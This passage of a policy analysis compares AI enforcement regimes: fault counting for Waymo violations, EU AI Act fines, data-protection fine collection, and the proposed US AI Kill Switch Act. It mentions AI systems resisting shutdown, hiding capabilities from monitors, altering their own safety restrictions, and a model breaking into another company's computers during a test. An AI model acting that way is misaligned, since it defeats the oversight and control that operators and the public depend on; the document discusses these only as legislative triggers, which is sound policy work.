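A single software fault can produce many violations. Of the 83 tickets Waymo had received in Austin, 64 came from one parking behavior, according to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026). An enforcer that counts every violation would record 83, while one that counts underlying faults would record 20 at most. Counting faults avoids stopping a whole system because one error happened often, but once the operator has received a penalty point for a fault, repeating it adds no further penalty. A compromise is to count the fault once, allow a fixed time for the repair, and count every violation after that deadline.

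Large operators also collect points faster. Waymo, which runs most of California's driverless service, was involved in 536 of the 572 driverless-car crashes that the state had recorded in 2026 by November 19, according to Land Line. Dividing points by miles driven or cases handled lets the enforcer compare operators. The enforcer may still want to cap the total, since a company's millions of safe miles elsewhere don't protect people near a construction site.

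The enforcer then has to decide what the points attach to.

| Points attach to | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle or copy of the program | easy to identify, for example from a number plate | violations by the same software are spread over thousands of records |
| The software version | matches the likely source of the fault | an update starts a new record |
| The company | reaches whoever can pay for a repair | a new legal entity may start a new record |

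Police in California must write the car's number plate on each notice, but not its software version. If 100 violations were spread evenly over 4,488 cars with the same software, hardly any car would have more than one violation. The DMV can ask the company for the version afterwards, and would need it to recognise a common fault.

Attaching points to a version creates the opposite problem, because an operator with 11 points could release a trivial update and start again at zero. But if no update removed points, a real repair wouldn't immediately lower the operator's total. The enforcer could keep the points after an update and cancel those from a particular fault only when an independent test shows that the new version no longer has it. If the same kind of violation happened again, the enforcer would restore the cancelled points. California's scheme leaves open how an update affects points.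 A company has to apply for an amended permit before it makes any of seven listed changes, such as adding a new type of road or raising the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, but a software update isn't on the list.

If points attach to the company, it could escape them by moving the system to a new subsidiary. California makes this harder, because a new company must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy ordinary cars, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). But a fleet of 500 cars driving 100 miles a day would cover each distance in a day, and the paperwork would probably take longer. A company might be able to transfer a program that runs on rented servers to a new subsidiary in an afternoon.

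The simplest protection is a rule that the record follows the system to any new owner and also stays with the company that controlled it. The buyer of a system with 11 points would then inherit them and presumably pay less for it, and the seller couldn't start afresh with a copy. Where one company develops the software, another installs it and a third runs the service, the enforcer could give each of them a record and assign points according to who could have prevented the violation. That requires investigating each violation, so for minor ones it may be better to charge the operator and let the companies divide the cost by contract.

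## Check a law or bill against these tests

Anyone judging a real law can ask the same questions of it as of the invented regimes in the running example:

- What triggers a sanction?
- Who detects violations?
- How soon must the company report them?
- How does the maximum penalty compare with what the company gains?
- How narrow can a stop be?
- What ends it?

The EU's AI Act, which is partly in force, includes both fines and powers to halt AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, also includes both, but its fines mainly support the power to halt. California's and New York's laws rely on modest fines.

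### Fines under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. National authorities enforce most of the rules for systems, and the European Commission enforces the rules for models. Article 99 sets the maximum fines for systems, and Article 101 sets them for models. Each maximum is a fixed sum or a share of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher.

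| Violation | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practice, such as social scoring | €35 million or 7% |
| Most other duties for AI systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Misleading a national authority | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Any violation by the provider of a general-purpose model, including misleading the Commission | €15 million or 3% |

For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99 caps fines at whichever figure is lower. If the operator in the running example had a turnover of $20 million a year, it would face a fine of at most $600,000 for most violations. At a detection probability of 0.2, the expected fine would be at most $120,000, which is enough to deter both the minor and the grave violation. But it would take a fine of $2.5 million to make the operator bear the full harm of the grave one.

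The lower maximum for misleading an authority gives companies a reason to lie. Suppose an honest answer would certainly lead to a 3% fine. A company that lies pays nothing if it succeeds and 4% if it is caught, so its expected fine is lower than 3% whenever the chance of discovery is below 75%. Authorities can weaken this incentive by fining honest companies less, and under Article 99 they must consider whether the company reported the violation itself. If they halved the fine for an honest company to 1.5%, lying would lower the expected fine only when the chance of discovery was below 37.5%.

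### How Europe finds violations and halts systems

The Commission can request documents from a model's provider and can test the model directly or through independent experts. Companies that build products on the model can complain to the Commission, and a panel of scientists can alert it to risks. The Commission therefore relies less on the provider's honesty to detect problems, though it has few people to do this work.

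Reporting deadlines depend on the harm. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within ten days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which several large developers have signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days for these reports. All these deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has more time to report them.

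A national authority can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk. If the company doesn't comply, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system on its national market. The stop can be fairly narrow because the authority can start by demanding a correction.

For general-purpose models, Article 93 lets the Commission request that the provider reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its turnover. For a company that earns a quarter of its revenue in the EU, the maximum fine equals about 44 days of EU revenue, so it might prefer the fine to a longer withdrawal. Article 101 has no daily fine for continued refusal, though the Commission could presumably open a second case.

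Article 93 doesn't set an end date for a restriction or a test for lifting it. The Commission can accept a provider's commitments, make them binding and close the case, so it would probably negotiate the end of a restriction with the provider.

### Which European duties apply now

Much of this isn't yet in force. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the main dates. The bans on prohibited practices have applied since February 2025, and the Commission can already enforce the duties for general-purpose models. Models already on the market when those duties began in August 2025 have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

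The duties for high-risk systems start on December 2, 2027, for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028, for AI inside products such as medical devices. A bank that scores loan applicants with AI therefore has another year before most of these duties apply. The deadlines in Article 73 cover only high-risk systems, so they will also have little effect until then. Providers whose systems already generated synthetic content had until December 2, 2026, to meet the rules on marking it.

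According to Mills, the Commission sent information requests about safety, security and copyright to more than 30 AI companies on September 1, 2026, its first enforcement actions under the new powers. A request is an easy first step, since the Commission can already fine a company that ignores it or gives a misleading answer. The requests don't show whether the Commission would use its power to withdraw a model.

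### What happened to large data-protection fines

The EU's data protection law has had percentage-based fines since 2018, so it offers the best evidence on how such fines work in practice. Its maximum is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities have imposed some large fines, but these have usually been well below the maximum. In May 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending European users' data to the United States. That was roughly 1.1% of Meta's 2022 revenue, or a little over a quarter of the maximum.

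Proposed fines can also shrink before they are final. In 2019 the UK's data protection authority announced that it intended to fine British Airways £183 million and the hotel group Marriott £99 million over data breaches. A year later it fined them £20 million and £18.4 million. The pandemic had hurt both companies, but it accounted for only £4 million of the airline's reduction. A company that expects such reductions will take the first figure less seriously.

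The campaign group noyb calculated in January 2025 that only 1.3% of cases before the EU's data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 had led to a fine. Noyb wants tougher enforcement, and its figure doesn't measure how often serious violations go unpunished, because many complaints are minor or end in an agreement. The figure does suggest that a company is far less likely to be fined than to face a complaint.

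Collection can take years. The Irish authority has imposed more than €4 billion in fines since 2020 but had collected about €20 million, or 0.5%, according to Irish press reports in early 2026. Most of the rest was under appeal, and the authority can't collect a fine until a court confirms it. Companies as rich as Meta can pay if the courts uphold the fines, but they keep the use of the money until then. Some fines may also be cancelled, as Italy's fine against OpenAI was.

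Collecting from a company with no presence in Europe is harder still, and a daily fine works no better than a single one against such a company. In October 2022 the French authority fined Clearview AI €20 million and ordered it to stop collecting data on people in France and delete what it had. It gave Clearview two months to comply and set a further fine of €100,000 for each day it was late. In May 2023 the authority charged it another €5.2 million, equivalent to 52 days of the daily fine. The Dutch authority, which fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, said that earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct and that it was considering whether to hold the directors personally liable.

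A company might therefore treat the AI Act's 3% maximum as a much smaller sum. Suppose the authority detects one violation in five and sets fines at a quarter of the maximum, and half of those fines survive appeal. The expected cost is then 0.075% of turnover, or about $49 million for a company with $65 billion in turnover. These proportions are guesses, but an enforcer that considers only the maximum will greatly overestimate the deterrent.

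### What the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices. It would cover a company only if the company offers such a system to others and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

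The department could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of incident qualify:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
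- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second trigger has a minimum level of harm. The fourth, read literally, could cover a customer-service program that learned to end conversations quickly instead of solving problems, since nobody intended that goal. The department probably wouldn't shut down a major system for that, and the bill requires orders to be proportionate to the incident. But companies can't tell in advance how serious an unintended goal has to be before the department acts, and a published list of examples would help them judge.

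The triggers are also narrow in that an incident must already have happened. The department couldn't issue an emergency order just because tests suggested that a system would soon cause a disaster. But concealment and sabotage count even if they do no damage, so some warning signs would be enough for an order.

The bill excludes incidents during red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) or other structured testing. Turkey's Anadolu Agency points out that the Hugging Face intrusion, the immediate reason for introducing the bill, therefore might not have triggered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that one of the models was unreleased, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others.

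The exclusion for red-teaming isn't entirely clear. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a lawyer could argue that a test is no longer controlled once the model has broken into another company's computers. Congress could settle this by excluding only incidents that stay inside the test environment. That would let companies provoke dangerous behavior in tests, which they need to do, without excusing harm outside the test environment.

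### Reports, orders and appeals

The bill would give a company 15 days after learning of an incident to report it to the department. That deadline is reasonable for a full account of what went wrong, but too long for a first warning about a system resisting shutdown. The department could investigate and demand documents, but the bill doesn't provide for routine inspections, so detection would depend largely on the companies.

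Under the Lieu and Moran bill, every covered company would have to be able to stop its system from processing requests, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) also lists throttling, or slowing the system down. But the bill only tells the department to consider requiring that, along with the ability to disable a single capability or move customers to an earlier version.

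The power to suspend particular accounts would allow some narrower stops, though it wouldn't have helped Anthropic tell foreign users from Americans in June. Requiring the ability to disable single capabilities would be a clear improvement.

A company that receives an order would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then check. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order. The department would have five days to decide, and if it did nothing in that time, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

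A company halted by mistake could therefore wait up to a week for an answer from the department that made the mistake. A week's stop would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue about $9.6 million, and a company with $65 billion about $1.25 billion. An outside reviewer with the same five-day deadline would make the appeal more credible without slowing it.

The bill doesn't set an end date for an order or a condition for lifting it. It requires a report to Congress on the incident and the order, but sets no deadline for the report. An order could therefore end through negotiation, as the one against Anthropic's models did. The department could prevent this by specifying in each order what must be fixed and how the fix will be tested.

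### When defiance is cheaper than stopping

A company that defied an emergency order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. That maximum is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that takes in $500 million a year (about $1.4 million a day), but only about 11% of the daily revenue of one that takes in $65 billion a year (about $178 million a day). If the fine were the only consequence, the larger company could find defiance cheaper than stopping.

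If the service that the order would stop brings in $7.3 billion a year, the fine equals the lost revenue. The break-even point is actually higher, because a company that stops the service saves some of its running costs. If those savings came to 60% of revenue, the break-even point would be about $18 billion a year. At $65 billion a year, the company would still lose more by stopping than by paying the fine.

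The fine is a better deterrent when the order is narrow. If an order disabled a feature that brought in 2% of the larger company's revenue, complying would lose the company about $3.6 million a day, far less than the $20 million it would lose by refusing. This gives a department worried about defiance another reason to choose the narrowest stop that contains the fault.

If a company defied the order, the department could also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to enforce it. A company that ignored the court would risk further penalties for contempt, and probably the loss of government contracts and cautious customers. Open defiance therefore seems unlikely, but a company could comply slowly. The bill requires action "as soon as practicable", and the larger company would earn more from each day of delay than the maximum fine. Congress could remove this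 incentive by capping the fine at $20 million or twice the system's daily revenue, whichever is higher.

For other violations, such as failing to maintain a shutdown mechanism, the maximum fine is $2 million a day. Over a year, this comes to $730 million, about 1.1% of the larger company's revenue. That should be enough, because building and testing the mechanism would presumably cost far less. A company gains far less by neglecting the mechanism than by keeping a profitable system running.

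The department would have to give notice and offer a hearing before imposing a fine. It would also have to consider the violation's gravity, whether the company had disclosed it voluntarily, and any previous violations. A minor violation that the company corrected within 30 days of discovering it wouldn't count. These rules resemble an escalating scheme, although the bill doesn't specify how much each factor should change the fine.

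### Support, objections and prospects

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes several of the bill's supporters. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argues that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models when something goes wrong. This is the strongest argument for the bill, because a company that discovers during an emergency that its shutdown mechanism doesn't work can't comply with an order to shut a model down, however well drafted the order is. The Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, says AI should keep advancing but people should remain able to control it.

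Some objections to the order against Anthropic's models apply here too. Maldonado wanted companies to receive written notice and time to repair a fault before most stops, and the bill guarantees neither. It does limit the department's discretion somewhat by requiring that an incident has occurred. But an order only has to be proportionate to the incident, and the bill doesn't explicitly require the department to weigh the losses of hospitals or other customers. The bill mentions the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure only as something to consider when writing the general rules.

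The official record of the U.S. Congress lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on July 23, 2026. On November 26 it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it. He would then be in a stronger position, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and Democrats have won majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The president could still veto the bill.

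### State laws and the Schatz-Warner bill

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that breaks its own plan, makes certain false statements or fails to report such an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the penalty.

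Developers write the plans themselves, so they can also lower their risk of penalties by promising less. If a developer promises to test every release for a particular danger, a regulator can fine it for missing one test. It is much harder to fine a developer that promised only "appropriate" testing. To prevent this, a regulator would have to set some of the limits itself.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's law includes a procedure for halting a dangerous system.

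PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports that US Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim have proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The bill would set up a safety board under the Commerce Department and require companies to share new models with the government before releasing them (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). Schatz argues that the companies shouldn't regulate themselves. The three senators tried to force a vote on the bill around the beginning of October. According to Mills, the bill dates from September 24 and sets penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

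The table shows how long two companies would take to earn each maximum penalty, if all their revenue came from AI.

| Maximum penalty | Company earning $500 million a year | Company earning $65 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, prohibited practice: 7% of turnover | 26 days | 26 days |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model: 3% of turnover | 11 days | 11 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act, one day of defying an order: $20 million | 15 days | 2.7 hours |
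| AI Kill Switch Act, one day of another violation: $2 million | 1.5 days | 16 minutes |
| RAISE Act, repeated violation: $3 million | 2.2 days | 24 minutes |
| SB 53, one violation: $1 million | 18 hours | 8 minutes |
| Schatz-Warner bill, one violation for one day: $250,000 | 4.4 hours | 2 minutes |

Only the EU's maximum penalties grow with the company. The fixed American sums may be enough for duties that cost little to meet, such as filing a report, but they are much weaker when compliance delays a product. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day, and sharing it with the government would delay its release by a month. If the company released it at once and this counted as one violation, the Schatz-Warner penalty would take only $250,000 of each day's $10 million. The law's effect would then depend on whether each model, release or customer counted as a separate violation, and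 on whether the government could block the release.

Federal law may displace the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would require developers to report safety incidents and submit to outside reviews. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Lori Trahan is now reworking the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to Lau and colleagues. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

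For now, a developer that operates in all these places should plan for the shortest deadlines. Its staff must be able to recognise an emergency and alert the authorities within 24 hours, and report most other serious incidents within two or three days. They can't do that if they first have to find out who in the company is allowed to report.
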